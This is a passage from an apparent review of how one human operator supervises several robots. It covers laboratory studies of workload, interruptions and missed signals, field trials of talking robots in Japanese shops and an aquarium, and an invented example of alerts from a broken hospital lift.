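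Sharing one person's attention among several robots reduces performance much less when the robots can carry on alone. *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) describes robots that push objects aside to reach a target, with occasional guidance from a person. The researchers compared guiding one robot at a time through 20 scenes with guiding four at once. With a limit of five minutes per scene, the 20 scenes could take up to 100 minutes of the operator's time one by one, but only up to 25 minutes in groups of four. Planning took slightly longer in groups, and the success rate was lower. A company that shares one operator among many indoor robots makes a similar trade-off, accepting a small loss in each robot's performance to save a large amount of labour.

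The method of control also affects how much a second task slows the first. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026), 16 people operated a robotic arm while also responding to a monitoring task. They used either a joystick or supervisory control, in which they gave instructions partly by looking. On average, monitoring slowed the arm work less under supervisory control. The mean NASA-TLX workload score was 18.3 with supervisory control and 32.5 with the joystick. Accuracy and response time on the monitoring task were nearly identical. People apparently kept up the monitoring in both conditions, and the extra demand of the joystick slowed the arm work instead. An operator who steers one delivery robot by hand while watching nineteen others might also let the steering slow down, or might stop watching the others. The experiment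 doesn't show which would happen, because an operator's priorities depend on instructions and on which failures get the operator into trouble.

### The cost of switching

Operators lose time when they switch from one problem to another, and again when they return to the interrupted work. Researchers isolate this delay by comparing how fast people act when they repeat a task with how fast they act when they switch tasks.

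Squire and Parasuraman (2010), in *Effects of automation and task load on task switching during human supervision*, had people supervise four or eight partly autonomous robots in a simulated game of capture the flag. People acted faster when repeating a task than when switching to a different one. Switching also took longer when the robots were more highly automated. The number of robots did not affect the extra time needed to switch.

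One plausible reason for the effect of automation is that a less involved person has more to catch up on. If so, better robots would need help less often, but each request would take longer to handle. A company could not then use its old handling time to calculate how many more robots an operator can supervise.

Switching cost was no higher with eight robots than with four, while Olsen and Wood found that effort per robot rises with the number in use. Both findings can hold, because Olsen and Wood's idea of effort includes deciding which robot to help, whereas switching cost compares one kind of action with another. Participants in the capture-the-flag game also chose when to switch, so they could wait for a convenient stopping point. Indoor operators cannot put off a help request from a robot in front of a lift in the same way, so their switching cost may be higher than in the game.

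*Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018), a review of how people control robot swarms, similarly reports that people can take a long time to recover from an interruption and regain situation awareness about their main task. It also reports that constant switching is associated with slower responses and more errors. This evidence comes from other vehicles and tasks, and it doesn't provide a figure in seconds that a company could add to a delivery robot's handling time.

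### A second task during a help request

In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could still help a stopped, simulated self-driving shuttle while holding something else in memory. The problems resemble those of an indoor robot. A puddle reflected the surrounding buildings and the shuttle could not determine whether it was safe to continue, a parked vehicle blocked the lane, or a road was closed. The participant accepted the request, looked through the cameras, and cleared the shuttle to continue, drew a path around the obstacle or chose another route.

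The analysis covers 34 people, all with the kind of technical qualification German law requires of such operators. For the second task, participants heard a recorded digit every five seconds. In the easier version, they said whether each digit matched the one before it. In the harder version, they compared it with the digit two places earlier, so they had to keep more digits in mind. The table shows the published results averaged over the three traffic problems.

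| Measure | No second task | Easier second task | Harder second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to accept the request | 7.0 s | 6.2 s | 6.1 s |
| Time from accepting to solving | 43.5 s | 40.6 s | 47.4 s |
| Self-rated situation awareness (−5 to 13) | 7.6 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Workload, NASA-TLX (1 to 21) | 6.5 | 8.7 | 10.3 |

Adding the digit task had no significant effect on how quickly people accepted a request. People took 6.8 seconds longer to solve the problem with the harder digit task than with the easier one, but neither solving time differed significantly from the time without digits. Everyone did the trials without digits first, so practice probably made the later trials faster and hid some of the slowdown. The comparison between the two digit tasks is more trustworthy because the researchers balanced their order.

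Schrank and colleagues explain the difference between accepting and solving a request by the mental resources each needs. Accepting is the same click every time and needs little working memory. Solving requires holding the scene in mind and choosing an action, which competes with remembering digits. Participants may also have accepted quickly because they had good reason to expect the request, which came after 25 seconds of driving in every trial. The result shows that a busy person can promptly accept an expected alert, but it provides little evidence about how people respond to an alert that arrives after forty quiet minutes.

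A manager who measured only the time to first response would not notice that operators were taking longer to help each robot. The increase from 40.6 to 47.4 seconds is about 17 per cent. In the earlier example of one operator with 20 delivery robots, an increase of that size would raise the handling time from 2 minutes to about 2.3 and the mean wait from 2.5 minutes to about 3.9.

The drop in situation awareness is harder to interpret. The questionnaire score was the person's rated understanding, minus the demands on their attention, plus the attention they had available. A person who understood the scene equally well but found the situation more demanding would therefore get a lower score. The blanked-screen method would have distinguished lower understanding from higher demand. The workload result is clearer because all three conditions differed significantly from one another, although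 even the highest average was only about the middle of the scale.

Schrank and colleagues question whether operators should have duties beyond helping vehicles, and suggest that somebody else communicate with passengers. A hospital could likewise have one person phone the wards and another handle the robots, at least on shifts with two people.

### Interruptions while monitoring

The digits in that experiment ran alongside the main task, but many interruptions in a control room replace it, because the operator has to leave the camera feeds to fix a robot or reply to a colleague. *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks* (Dahiya, Cai and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of interruption.

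In one experiment, 39 participants watched recorded camera feeds from wheeled robots driving through a building with light foot traffic. About half watched four robots and the others watched nine. The researchers had planted faults in which a robot stopped, turned in circles or swung from side to side. Participants had to select the faulty robot and press a button, which reported the fault and fixed it.

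Each person worked for two minutes under each of three conditions. In the first, nothing interrupted them. In the second, after 15 to 40 seconds of monitoring, a notification led to a fault-correction screen, where they watched a video of a possibly faulty robot and answered questions about it. In the third, the notification led to a message of up to 85 characters that they had to retype for a colleague. The researchers varied the order of the conditions.

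With four robots, most people reported more than 70 per cent of the faults in every condition. With nine, they reported a smaller share of faults and took longer to respond. Neither kind of interruption significantly affected the share of faults reported or the response time.

The response times leave out the most obvious delay caused by an interruption, because if a robot failed while the participant was away from the monitoring screen, timing started only when they returned. An 85-character message takes about 25 seconds to type at an ordinary speed, so a robot that failed as the typing began would have waited that long before timing started. The response times therefore show only whether participants were slower to notice faults after they returned.

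The share of faults reported does not depend on that clock, but it is a coarse measure. Robots were faulty for about 29.5 per cent of the time and the average fault lasted 30 seconds. A two-minute session with four robots therefore had roughly five faults, and missing one lowered a person's score by about 20 percentage points. That much variation could easily hide a moderate effect of interruptions. Dahiya and colleagues offer another explanation, that the faults in their study were visible in a few seconds of video and required hardly any memory. An interruption would be more harmful to an operator who has to remember that one robot was waiting for a nurse and another had a doubtful map.

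Workload rose even though performance did not measurably fall. Participants gave higher NASA-TLX ratings with messages than with fault correction or no interruptions, both with four robots and with nine. Fault correction raised workload significantly with four robots but not with nine. On a 20-point scale, participants rated switching to a message about 2.8 points harder than switching to fault correction, and returning to the robots afterwards 3.2 points harder. People can probably maintain their performance for two minutes by trying harder, but it is unknown whether they could do so for a whole shift.

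Dahiya and colleagues attribute the extra burden of messages to their being unrelated to the robots. This may be right, but the tasks also required different work, since one involved typing out a text and the other answering questions about a video. An unrelated interruption that took one click might have bothered people less than a related one that took a minute. Hussein and Abbass report almost the opposite for people doing several tasks at once, whose load rises most when the tasks are similar or draw on the same mental resources. Both findings could hold if similar tasks interfere with each other when they overlap but are easier to switch between.

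Dahiya and colleagues suggest holding back unrelated messages until monitoring ends, and giving monitoring and fault correction to different people. Holding back messages is easy, but an indoor operator's monitoring may last the whole shift, so the software would have to detect a quiet moment to deliver them. If the roles are split, the person monitoring has to hand over each problem, and the person correcting it has to develop their own understanding of it.

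### Missed signals and the most visible problem

Operators can miss most of the information on their screen. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, measured this with 16 people who supervised a simulated drone and ground robot in five-minute military missions. The participants identified targets that the drone had found, helped the ground robot when it stopped, and pressed a key when they heard or saw their call sign. They also had to watch a map and press the space bar if they noticed a symbol jump two grid squares, which happened eight times in each mission.

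While working with the drone, people noticed 42.2 per cent of the jumps when a mission had 10 targets and 28.1 per cent when it had 20. They had less attention left for the map, although its size and brightness had not changed. Psychologists call the failure to notice a change in plain view "change blindness". An indoor operator might similarly fail to notice that a robot's symbol had moved into the wrong corridor while its status was still green.

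When the ground robot stopped, its status bar flashed until the person dealt with it. During those stops, people noticed only 13.3 per cent of the jumps, compared with an average of 35.2 per cent during drone work. The number of targets no longer affected the rate, possibly because it was already too low to fall much further. The alert drew people's attention to the most visible problem, the stopped robot, and they became less likely to notice anything else.

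The cause could be the flashing itself or the work that came with it, since the operator also had to open the robot's view and decide whether to reroute the robot. A subtler alert would help if the flashing was the cause, but if it was the work, the software would instead have to detect the second problem by itself or repeat the message once the operator was free.

People were also slower to help the ground robot when they had to listen more carefully. With 20 targets, they took an average of 3.8 seconds to respond to a stop when most of the call signs were their own, and 5.9 seconds when only a few were. Reaction times stayed steady at the remote-vehicle workplace, but they were measured differently. Schrank and colleagues timed the click that accepted a request, while Parasuraman and colleagues timed the response that restarted the robot, which includes making a decision.

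The participants also answered yes-or-no questions during the mission, such as whether enemy troops were in a certain sector. They got an average of 2.67 out of 4 right, and neither more targets nor a harder listening task changed this significantly. Guessing would give an average of 2, so the score had little room to drop. Four questions per mission may also be too few to detect the loss of situation awareness that the map task detected.

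These were two vehicles on a crowded military display, and only some signals came with an alert. A help request from an indoor robot stays on the screen until somebody claims it, so an operator can still answer it late. The low detection rates matter more for failures that trigger no help request.

### Speed against accuracy

A deadline makes people stop collecting evidence earlier, so they decide faster and make more mistakes. For example, an operator whose robot has stopped might look at the camera and guess that the corridor is blocked, without checking the map, which would have shown that the robot had lost its position.

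An invented example shows how this affects an indoor fleet. Suppose a problem has two possible causes, and each look at the evidence takes 5 seconds and points to the right one 70 per cent of the time. The looks are independent, and the operator goes with the majority. Sending the instruction takes another 20 seconds. If the instruction is wrong, the robot loses a further 3 minutes before the operator gets back to it and starts again.

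| Looks before deciding | Correct decisions | Operator's time per solved problem | Robot's delay per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 36 s | 113 s |
| 3 | 78% | 45 s | 94 s |
| 5 | 84% | 54 s | 89 s |

One quick look takes the least operator time, even after counting the repeated attempts, but five looks leave the robot standing still for less time. Seven would give about the same delay as five, and nine a slightly longer one. The example leaves out that quick decisions also shorten the queue for other robots. It also treats a wrong instruction as only a delay, which would greatly understate the harm if the mistake sent a heavy robot towards a patient.

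No experiment appears to have varied the deadline for people supervising several robots and measured how their error rate changes. Parasuraman and colleagues gave everyone the same deadlines, 6 seconds to identify a target and 5 to acknowledge a call sign. A late response counted as a miss, which is different from a hasty wrong answer. Doubling the number of targets did not significantly change how accurately or quickly people identified them. Gao and colleagues reasonably warn that limiting the time per robot may raise the error rate, but the experiments here do not show by how much.

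### When there is too little to do

Hussein and Abbass report that both very low and very high workload can harm performance. When almost nothing happens, operators become less alert and begin to observe rather than supervise. They lose track of what the automation is doing and are much less able to step in when it fails. Researchers call this being out of the loop.

Rare events also make people slower to respond, even when they are not idle. In the experiment with the drone and the ground robot, every mission had 20 call signs, but the number that were the participant's own varied. People took an average of 2.3 seconds to acknowledge their own call sign when there were 16 of them, and 3.4 seconds when there were only 4. Part of the difference may be that people with 16 calls could prepare to press the key almost every time, while those with 4 had to check first.

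Reliable fleets create these conditions. If each of 20 robots needs help once in an eight-hour shift, the operator gets a request every 24 minutes on average and has little reason to look at the screen in between. An alert will probably get their attention, as the quick clicks at the remote-vehicle workplace suggest, but they will then know almost nothing about what is happening in the building. A failure that triggers no alert is worse, because the operator has learned from hours of watching that usually nothing is wrong.

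Adding robots to keep the operator busy would be risky because requests come in bursts, and the number that keeps the operator busy on a quiet night may be too many at lunchtime. Office work could fill the time between requests, but Dahiya and colleagues found that people considered unrelated tasks harder to leave and return from.

Hussein and Abbass review existing studies, many of them on drones and other vehicles, so they give no threshold at which an indoor operator has too little to do. An experiment on adjustable automation that compared underload, normal load and overload gives more direct evidence.

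### Information and deadlines have not been separated

To find out whether to show supervisors less information or allow them more time, a company would need an experiment that varies the two separately. No such experiment appears to exist for people supervising indoor service robots, although there may be one outside the robotics literature. Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski list the factors that studies combined with the number of robots. These include the environment, the video display, connection delay and the reliability of the automation, but not deadlines.

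Most studies vary the number of robots. When Dahiya and colleagues increased it from four to nine, participants had more than twice as many feeds to watch and faults to report. The faults were also more likely to overlap, which left less time to report each one. All the feeds had to fit in the same half of the screen, so the pictures were presumably smaller. Participants reported a smaller share of the faults with nine robots, but the comparison doesn't show which of these changes was responsible.

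Adding work also leaves less time between tasks, even when the time allowed for each task stays the same. In the drone task, each target stayed visible for 6 seconds whether the mission had 10 targets or 20, but a new target appeared every 30 seconds on average with 10 and every 15 seconds with 20. Participants may therefore have missed map changes because they had more to process, because they had less time between tasks, or for both reasons.

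A cleaner experiment would keep the number of robots and help requests fixed. Half of the participants would see only the information needed for the current request, and the other half would also see routine status messages from the whole fleet. Within each half, some would have 10 seconds to send a robot into an open lift and others would have 40. If the extra messages increased errors at both deadlines, a filtered display would be a sensible remedy. If the short deadline increased errors with or without the extra messages, robots should ask for help earlier or wait for the next lift. If errors increased only when the extra messages and the short deadline were combined, fixing either one would be enough.

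Without such an experiment, the evidence that performance falls as robots are added is a good reason to limit the number of robots per operator, but it gives little guidance on whether to improve the display or extend the deadline for a given number of robots.

### Students and short sessions

The participants in these experiments had little in common with night-shift operators in their second year on the job. Dahiya and colleagues recruited students and personal contacts, none of whom had used a robot-monitoring interface before. Parasuraman and colleagues' participants were aged 18 to 26. Schrank and colleagues' participants were closest to the real workforce. They were qualified engineers, and 62 per cent had monitored technical systems before, but none was older than 31.

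Experience could change the results in either direction. An operator who knows a building will recognise at a glance that a robot outside the kitchen is waiting for the lunch trolleys. The same operator may also have learned to dismiss alerts from a robot that often stops for no reason, and could therefore miss a real problem. Newcomers to an experiment have not had time to develop either habit. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* did study expertise, but its simulation ended as soon as the participant placed a waypoint for the single robot, so it could not show how returning to other work affects operators.

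Participants in the interruption study monitored robots for a total of six minutes, with a minute's break between conditions. An eight-hour shift is 80 times as long. Schrank and colleagues' sessions lasted about two and a half hours, including training, questionnaires and breaks, and each traffic problem took less than a minute to solve. In *From Canada to Japan* (2025), people who operated a robot remotely rated mental demand about 15 per cent higher in their second session, which gives a slight hint of what longer use might do. The researchers suggest that fatigue might make breaks necessary. However, overall workload stayed low, and the increase in mental demand was the only significant difference among several comparisons, so it could be due to chance.

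Short sessions also need frequent faults to give researchers something to measure. In the interruption study, each robot was faulty almost a third of the time, so with nine robots and nobody reporting faults, two or three would typically be faulty at once. Participants therefore knew they would soon find a fault if they kept looking. This makes the study more informative about a lunchtime rush than about the quiet hours before it, when an operator may watch every feed for an hour and find nothing.

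## Field trials with robots in shops and public buildings

Customers in a shop walk away if a robot takes too long to answer, whereas most of the laboratory experiments had nobody waiting in front of the robot. In 2008, researchers at ATR, a research institute in Kyoto, began publishing tests of whether one remote operator could look after several robots that talk to people. Most of their trials used Robovie, a wheeled humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall, with two arms for pointing the way.

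### Four conversations and one operator

In *Simultaneous teleoperation of multiple social robots*, Glas, Kanda and colleagues (2008) had one person control up to four robots, all in conversation with users. The interface let the operator control one robot while monitoring the others. Robots often needed help at the same time, so the researchers added a technique that reduced these conflicts. They report that the system worked in laboratory trials based on real-world interactions.

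*Human-Robot Interaction in Public and Smart Spaces* (Glas, Kamei and colleagues, 2015) reviews about five years of research with robots in shops and public buildings, in which the robots did much of the work alone. Each robot planned its own speech, gestures and movements. The operator mostly supplied information the robot had failed to perceive, such as what a customer had just said, and corrected errors such as a wrong position on the map. The operator rarely had to take direct control, for instance to answer an unexpected question.

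Listening was therefore a large part of the operator's job. *Teleoperation of Multiple Social Robots* (Glas, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) calls helping with several conversations at once "auditory multitasking". This is harder than watching several cameras because an operator who turns to a conversation a minute late has missed the question, whereas a delivery robot blocked by a bed in a corridor will still be there.

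### Why conversation sets a harsher deadline than navigation

The queueing model from the delivery example shows how quickly delays in conversations grow as one operator supervises more robots. Suppose that each robot can talk by itself for an average of 45 seconds and then needs the operator for an average of 15. These times are invented, but each robot needs the operator for a quarter of the time, as in a train-station trial described below. With two robots, a quarter of the requests have to wait, for an average of 15 seconds. With four, 65 per cent have to wait, for an average of 24 seconds.

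A customer who asks where the toilets are expects a reply within a second or two, and after 24 seconds of silence will probably have asked somebody else. The same delay would be excellent for the 20 delivery robots, which waited 2.5 minutes on average. The number of robots that one operator can serve therefore depends on how long a customer will wait, which the fan-out formula leaves out.

A talking robot, unlike a stuck one, can often predict when it will need help, because its own question creates the need. For example, if a robot is about to ask a customer which shop they are looking for, the operator will have to listen to the answer. If the operator is busy with another robot, the first robot can talk about a new café for ten seconds before asking its question. The 2012 system by Glas and colleagues automated this kind of adjustment for four robots under the name "proactive timing control".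 The robots followed scripts with conditional branches, and the software spread out the moments when they needed the operator. Simulations and a laboratory experiment supported the method.

If the customer has already asked something, the robot can fill the delay before its reply by saying "um" or "hmm" and looking thoughtful. *How to Improve Human-Robot Interaction with Conversational Fillers* (2016) describes an experiment in which 26 children talked with a robot whose replies came from a hidden person. The children found the robot faster, more likeable and no less intelligent when it used such fillers. A student thesis, *Conversational Fillers for Response Delay Amelioration in Child-Robot Interaction*, includes a rare measurement of the person behind the robot. The experimenter who composed the replies had a slower and more variable heart rate when the robot used fillers, which suggests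 less stress. But the measurement comes from an experimenter with a single robot, and an "um" covers a few seconds at most.

A robot that is leading somebody through a mall can also slow down, which could, for example, delay its arrival at a crowded junction until the operator is free to watch. In *Supervisory control of multiple social robots for navigation*, Zheng, Glas and colleagues (2013) studied how slowly a robot can move before people mind, and found that people tolerate a slow robot better if it entertains them by talking on the way. They then built software that adjusts the behaviour of several moving robots so that one operator can manage them, within limits set by a safety model. They tested it in a shopping mall and report that it was effective.

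Delivery robots could use the same methods. For example, a robot stuck behind a hospital bed could tell passers-by that it is waiting for help, although this would not get the samples to the ward any sooner.

### Robots that talk and drive

When robots move around, their operator has to help with both conversation and navigation, which have different deadlines. Glas, Kanda and colleagues (2009), in *Field trial for simultaneous teleoperation of mobile social robots*, put four mobile robots in a shopping arcade under one operator. Their software ranked both kinds of request on one scale, treating conversation as real-time work and navigation as work that can wait. If one robot had a customer in front of it and another had lost its position in an empty aisle, a ranking like this would normally send the operator to the customer first. The researchers present the trial as a proof of concept.

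Operators sometimes have to correct navigation errors quickly, because in a shop these errors soon affect how robots treat customers. The 2015 review by Glas and colleagues describes two problems that were common in the early trials. When two robots had slightly wrong estimates of their positions, both would detect the same customer in need of help and approach. Sometimes a robot mistook another robot for a customer and offered it help. In the researchers' later system, central software assigned customers to robots and tracked everyone's position with laser sensors around the building, so the operator had less of this correcting to do. In one mall trial with such sensors, four robots talked to 414 people (Shiomi, Kanda and colleagues, 2009). Most shops and hospitals don't have these sensors, so their operators would probably have more errors to correct.

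### How many robots a customer will put up with

*How many social robots can one operator control?* (Zheng, Glas and colleagues, 2011) proposes customer satisfaction as a measure of how well the operator and the robots work together. A count of active robots would include one that chats about the weather while a customer waits for a real answer, but a measure based on satisfaction can penalize the team for that wait. The researchers studied what operators do while controlling a talking robot, calculated fan-out from a model of the team, and simulated its performance before installing the robots in a shopping mall. They describe the mall trial as successful.

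Predicting performance before installation is sensible because it avoids annoying real customers. But a trial with the predicted number of robots can show only that this number works. To find the limit, the researchers would have to deliberately run more robots than the operator could handle, and few malls would agree to that. Customer satisfaction also does not prove that the operator could keep up the pace for a whole shift.

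### Robots that ask for help or permission

*Field Trial of a Networked Robot at a Train Station* (Shiomi, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2011) covers a single robot, but it explains in more detail than most papers how the robot decided to call the operator. The robot greeted travellers, offered directions to 38 nearby places and played with children. It could recognise about 100 spoken words. When it needed help, a shape on the operator's screen turned red, and the operator chose the robot's next action.

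Some of the triggers were mechanical, such as an overloaded motor or a touch sensor that stayed pressed for more than five seconds. Others came from the conversation, such as the phrase "I don't understand". The researchers noticed that most people who get a wrong answer leave without complaining, so they also had the software check for patterns that suggested a failing conversation, for example when the robot offered directions and got no reply.

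The robot successfully guided 68 per cent of visitors. It asked for help in 84.7 per cent of the situations where it needed help, and the operator had to control it for 25 per cent of the time. At that rate, four robots would take up all of an operator's time, even if their requests never overlapped. The 15 per cent of situations in which the robot did not ask are the greater concern for a larger fleet, because an operator with four robots will probably be listening to a different conversation and cannot step in unasked as someone watching a single robot can.

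A robot that starts conversations has to decide whom to approach, and a bad choice annoys people. In *Adaptive Supervisory Control of a Communication Robot That Approaches Visitors* (Shiomi, Kanda and colleagues, 2009), a robot in a shopping mall chose people by how they walked and reacted to it, then asked the operator for permission to approach them. The software learned from the operator's answers so that it could ask less often. The operator controlled the robot for 34.9 per cent of the trial, and 86.5 per cent of the people the robot asked about were appropriate choices.

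Without the operator, then, the robot could have bothered roughly one unsuitable person for every six suitable ones. Whether it can safely ask less often depends on which questions the software drops. If it stops asking about people the operator would have refused, it will occasionally miss somebody who wanted help, but if it approaches people without asking because the operator would probably have agreed, it will sometimes bother someone unsuitable. The 86.5 per cent figure covers only the people the robot asked about, so it doesn't show whether either change would be safe.

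The operator must also give permission quickly, because the visitor keeps walking. In an Osaka shopping arcade where the ATR group ran several trials, people usually took about 20 seconds to pass through the robots' 20-metre section. Glas and colleagues tried to gain time by using laser sensor data to predict which of 300 typical routes each person would take. The correct route was among the top five predictions in 45 per cent of cases after 10 seconds, and in 71 per cent after 15 seconds. A robot that waits for the better prediction asks about a more suitable person but leaves the operator only a few seconds to answer.

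### Twin robots in an Osaka aquarium

Sakai, Kawata and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Dialogue Services Using Multiple Semiautonomous Robots in Multiple Locations*, gave the operator time by adding a second robot to every conversation. In November 2021 they set up two booths near the exit of Nifrel, an aquarium and museum in Osaka, with two small tabletop robots in each. One operator served both booths. The researchers hired two women as operators, neither of whom had worked in the museum before.

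The robots started each conversation on their own and asked visitors which animals and experiences they had liked. After each round of questions, the software showed the operator three souvenirs that might suit the visitor. She had a limited time to choose one and press a button to take over. If she didn't, the robots eventually recommended something from a script, so visitors she never reached still got a complete conversation.

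When the operator pressed the button to join a conversation, one robot first summed up the visitor's taste, for instance by mentioning white tigers, and asked the other to suggest a gift. This gave her time before she had to speak and let her join without having read the whole conversation. She then answered through the second robot, with software changing her voice to match the robot's. If she ran out of things to say, another button made the first robot ask a question, such as how much the item cost. In a busy hour that the researchers analysed on video, she used these buttons 2.1 times per conversation, and each use filled about 10 seconds.

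Conversations lasted six minutes on average. The operator spoke for only 45 seconds of that, but 81 seconds passed between her request to take over and when she handed back control. The robots therefore covered roughly 36 seconds before her turn, which was too long to fill with an "um".

In the busiest hour, the two booths held 17 conversations. If the operator had taken over in all of them, for 81 seconds each, she would have been busy for about 38 per cent of the hour, not counting time spent following the conversations and choosing souvenirs. This is well below the 70 per cent rule of thumb, yet she could not always reach both booths in time. In 194 cases she finished a recommendation in one booth while the other was occupied, and she started one there in 148 of them, or 76.3 per cent. Some failures came from unstable network connections and others from the operator not being free soon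 enough. Sakai and colleagues do not separate the two, so she was too late in at most 24 per cent of cases.

The same timings give a rough limit on how many booths one operator could handle. With visitors arriving one after another, each booth would need her for 81 of every 359 seconds, so she would be busy 68 per cent of the time with three booths and 91 per cent with four. Five booths would need more time than she has. Sakai and colleagues suggest predicting the maximum with a standard call-centre formula. That formula assumes that callers wait until somebody answers, whereas a souvenir recommendation is useless once the visitor has left. The shortest gap between one recommendation and the next request was 9 seconds, and the researchers think this may be because it was hard to understand a conversation in less time.

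### What the visitors thought

The researchers compared the operator's recommendations with the robots' own, using answers from 391 participants over 13 days. With the operator, people were keener to buy the souvenir and more likely to recommend the robots to a friend. There was no significant difference in how satisfied they said they were, how well they thought the robots understood them, or how natural or intrusive the recommendation seemed. Sakai and colleagues treat willingness to recommend as a measure of satisfaction and conclude that the operator raised it. A safer conclusion is that fewer people gave low marks, since the share who gave the robots 7 or 8 out of 10 rose and the share who gave 6 or less fell. The researchers suspect that talking to a robot and getting a free photo sticker pleased people whoever made the recommendation.

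Another weakness of the comparison is that the researchers assigned the two conditions at random but switched a conversation to the autonomous condition if the operator had difficulty managing it. This probably moved some visitors from the busiest moments into the comparison group. The results therefore describe visitors whom the operator reached, 286 of the 366 people or groups that finished a conversation on the days she worked. A mall deciding whether to hire an operator needs the average benefit over all visitors, including those she missed, which would presumably be smaller.

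None of these measures concerns the operator. Sakai and colleagues did not measure her fatigue or how easy the system was to use, and they call for research on how mental load changes with the number of booths. The trial shows that visitors accept two robots talking to each other while the operator gets ready, but not whether she found those 36 seconds restful or spent them worrying about the other booth.

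### What the work was like for operators

In *Local vs. Avatar Robot* (Baba, Song and colleagues, 2021), ten temporary workers in a Tokyo office building invited lunchtime passers-by to scan a code for a website that showed which restaurants had free tables. Each worker spent an hour doing this in person and an hour operating a small robot from another floor; half started with the robot. They earned a small bonus for every scan and rated their workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, using a scale up to 100.

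| Measure | Through the robot | In person |
|---|---|---|
| Passers-by who stopped | 9.5% | 3.2% |
| People who scanned the code, of those who stopped | 14.7% | 52.1% |
| People who scanned the code, of all passers-by | 0.84% | 1.40% |
| Overall workload | 53.3 | 60.6 |
| Mental demand | 70.0 | 61.9 |
| Physical demand | 17.5 | 53.7 |
| Time demand | 31.1 | 48.6 |
| Frustration | 40.2 | 54.2 |

The robot stopped three times as many people, but they were much less likely to do what it asked. Many of those who didn't scan the code hardly understood what it was for, apparently because they were paying attention to the robot. The overall rates in the third row do not differ significantly. Baba and colleagues take this as a sign that the robot can maintain performance, but workers got an average of only 1.55 scans, so one scan more or less makes a large difference. The trial cannot rule out that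 people working in person do considerably better.

Overall workload was significantly lower when operators worked through the robot than when they stood in the lobby, mainly because physical and time demands were lower. Physical demand differed most because the operators sat while using the robot. Mental demand was slightly higher through the robot, though not significantly. Operators said they had to study the video for facial expressions while thinking about what to say. An operator serving four robots would also sit, so the physical saving would be the same, but mental demand would probably rise with each extra conversation. The lower overall workload is therefore no reason to expect that running several robots is easier than standing in a lobby.

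The low time demand should be interpreted with similar caution. The ten workers approached people themselves, and one remarked that rushing wouldn't change anything. Operators who respond to robots' requests do not set their own pace, and several customers may ask them something at once, which never happened to these workers.

People with more years in customer service had a lower workload when working through the robot, as did more outgoing people. Some experienced workers said that being ignored hurt less through a screen. The study tested many correlations on ten people, so some of these links could be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that a company choosing operators for talking robots should consider experience with customers as well as technical skill.

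### Real customers and helpful researchers

Field trials expose robots to noise, children, crowds and people who leave mid-sentence, and no experiment with recorded video includes all of these. However, researchers have less control over what happens. In the Osaka trial, 708 visitors took part, but the analysis covers only 391 because others left early, skipped the questionnaire, answered it more than once or met a technical fault. Excluding the visitors who left early removes the best evidence of whether waiting for the operator drove people away.

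The trials also had help that an ordinary shop would not have. Staff at the aquarium printed the photo stickers, and in Tokyo the person who counted passers-by also directed the experiment. When a robot broke down, the ATR group could replace it and continue almost without interruption. Novelty also helped, since many people stopped just to see a robot. A supermarket in its tenth month with a robot could expect fewer curious customers and more with questions.

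The small number of operators is a more serious limit. Hundreds of visitors answered questions in Osaka, but only two operators worked there, so the trial provides a lot of evidence about visitors and little about how operators differ. In Tokyo, ten operators each worked with one robot for one hour. None of these trials measured the workload of many operators who each served several robots over full shifts.

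### What language models could change

These trials used much weaker speech technology than is available today. The robot at the station listened for about 100 words. The robots at the aquarium had a better recogniser, but they matched the visitor's words against prepared lists and filled in templates. A large language model could now handle many of the questions that the ATR robots needed a person to answer. Sakai and colleagues name such models as a possible improvement, but still expect operators to be useful for complicated problems and conversations that need empathy.

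If the operator handles only the conversations that go wrong, robots will run longer without help and one person may be able to supervise more of them. Glas and colleagues anticipated this in 2015, when they compared the future operator to a supervisor in a call centre. But the operator would then join a long, freely worded conversation after it had gone wrong, with a customer who is already annoyed, and a one-line summary might not be enough.

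A language model could also make failures harder to detect. The station robot asked for help when a conversation visibly broke down. If a model sends someone to the wrong platform, the conversation can still go smoothly and end with a thank-you, so the robot would not ask for help. No field trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested language models answering customers at several robots while one operator handles the exceptions. Such a trial would need to check a sample of the conversations that never reached the operator, as well as those that did.

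## Experiments on filtered displays and summarised alerts

Operators have to read the display before they can help a robot. Software can reduce this reading by hiding robots that need no help, grouping alerts with the same cause, ranking alerts by urgency, replacing raw values with a status indicator such as a coloured icon, or summarising events in words. Each method also removes or buries information the operator may need, which can make the display worse.

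### Thirty alerts from one broken lift

Suppose that lift B in a hospital stops between two floors at 12:04, when twelve of the hospital's forty robots depend on it. (The incident is invented.) The lift sends no fault message, so the fleet software has only the robots' own reports to go on. By 12:09 the operator has received this list, in order of arrival down each column:

| First ten alerts | Next ten | Last ten |
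|---|---|---|
| 12:05:02 Robot 12, connection lost | 12:06:22 Robot 5, no progress | 12:07:26 Robot 5, battery at 20% |
| 12:05:10 Robot 3, no reply from lift B | 12:06:30 Robot 3, delivery late | 12:07:33 Robot 4, no progress |
| 12:05:14 Robot 1, no reply from lift B | 12:06:38 Robot 9, no progress | 12:07:40 Robot 6, no reply from lift B |
| 12:05:31 Robot 7, no reply from lift B | 12:06:41 Robot 8, no reply from lift B | 12:07:44 Robot 11, robot in the way |
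| 12:05:40 Robot 3, no progress | 12:06:45 Robot 2, no progress | 12:07:52 Robot 5, delivery late |
| 12:05:44 Robot 1, no progress | 12:06:50 Robot 10, robot in the way | 12:08:01 Robot 2, delivery late |
| 12:05:52 Robot 5, no reply from lift B | 12:06:58 Robot 1, delivery late | 12:08:10 Robot 6, no progress |
| 12:06:01 Robot 7, no progress | 12:07:03 Robot 4, no reply from lift B | 12:08:14 Robot 11, no progress |
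| 12:06:08 Robot 9, robot in the way | 12:07:11 Robot 8, no progress | 12:08:25 Robot 4, delivery late |
| 12:06:15 Robot 2, no reply from lift B | 12:07:20 Robot 10, no progress | 12:08:31 Robot 6, delivery late |

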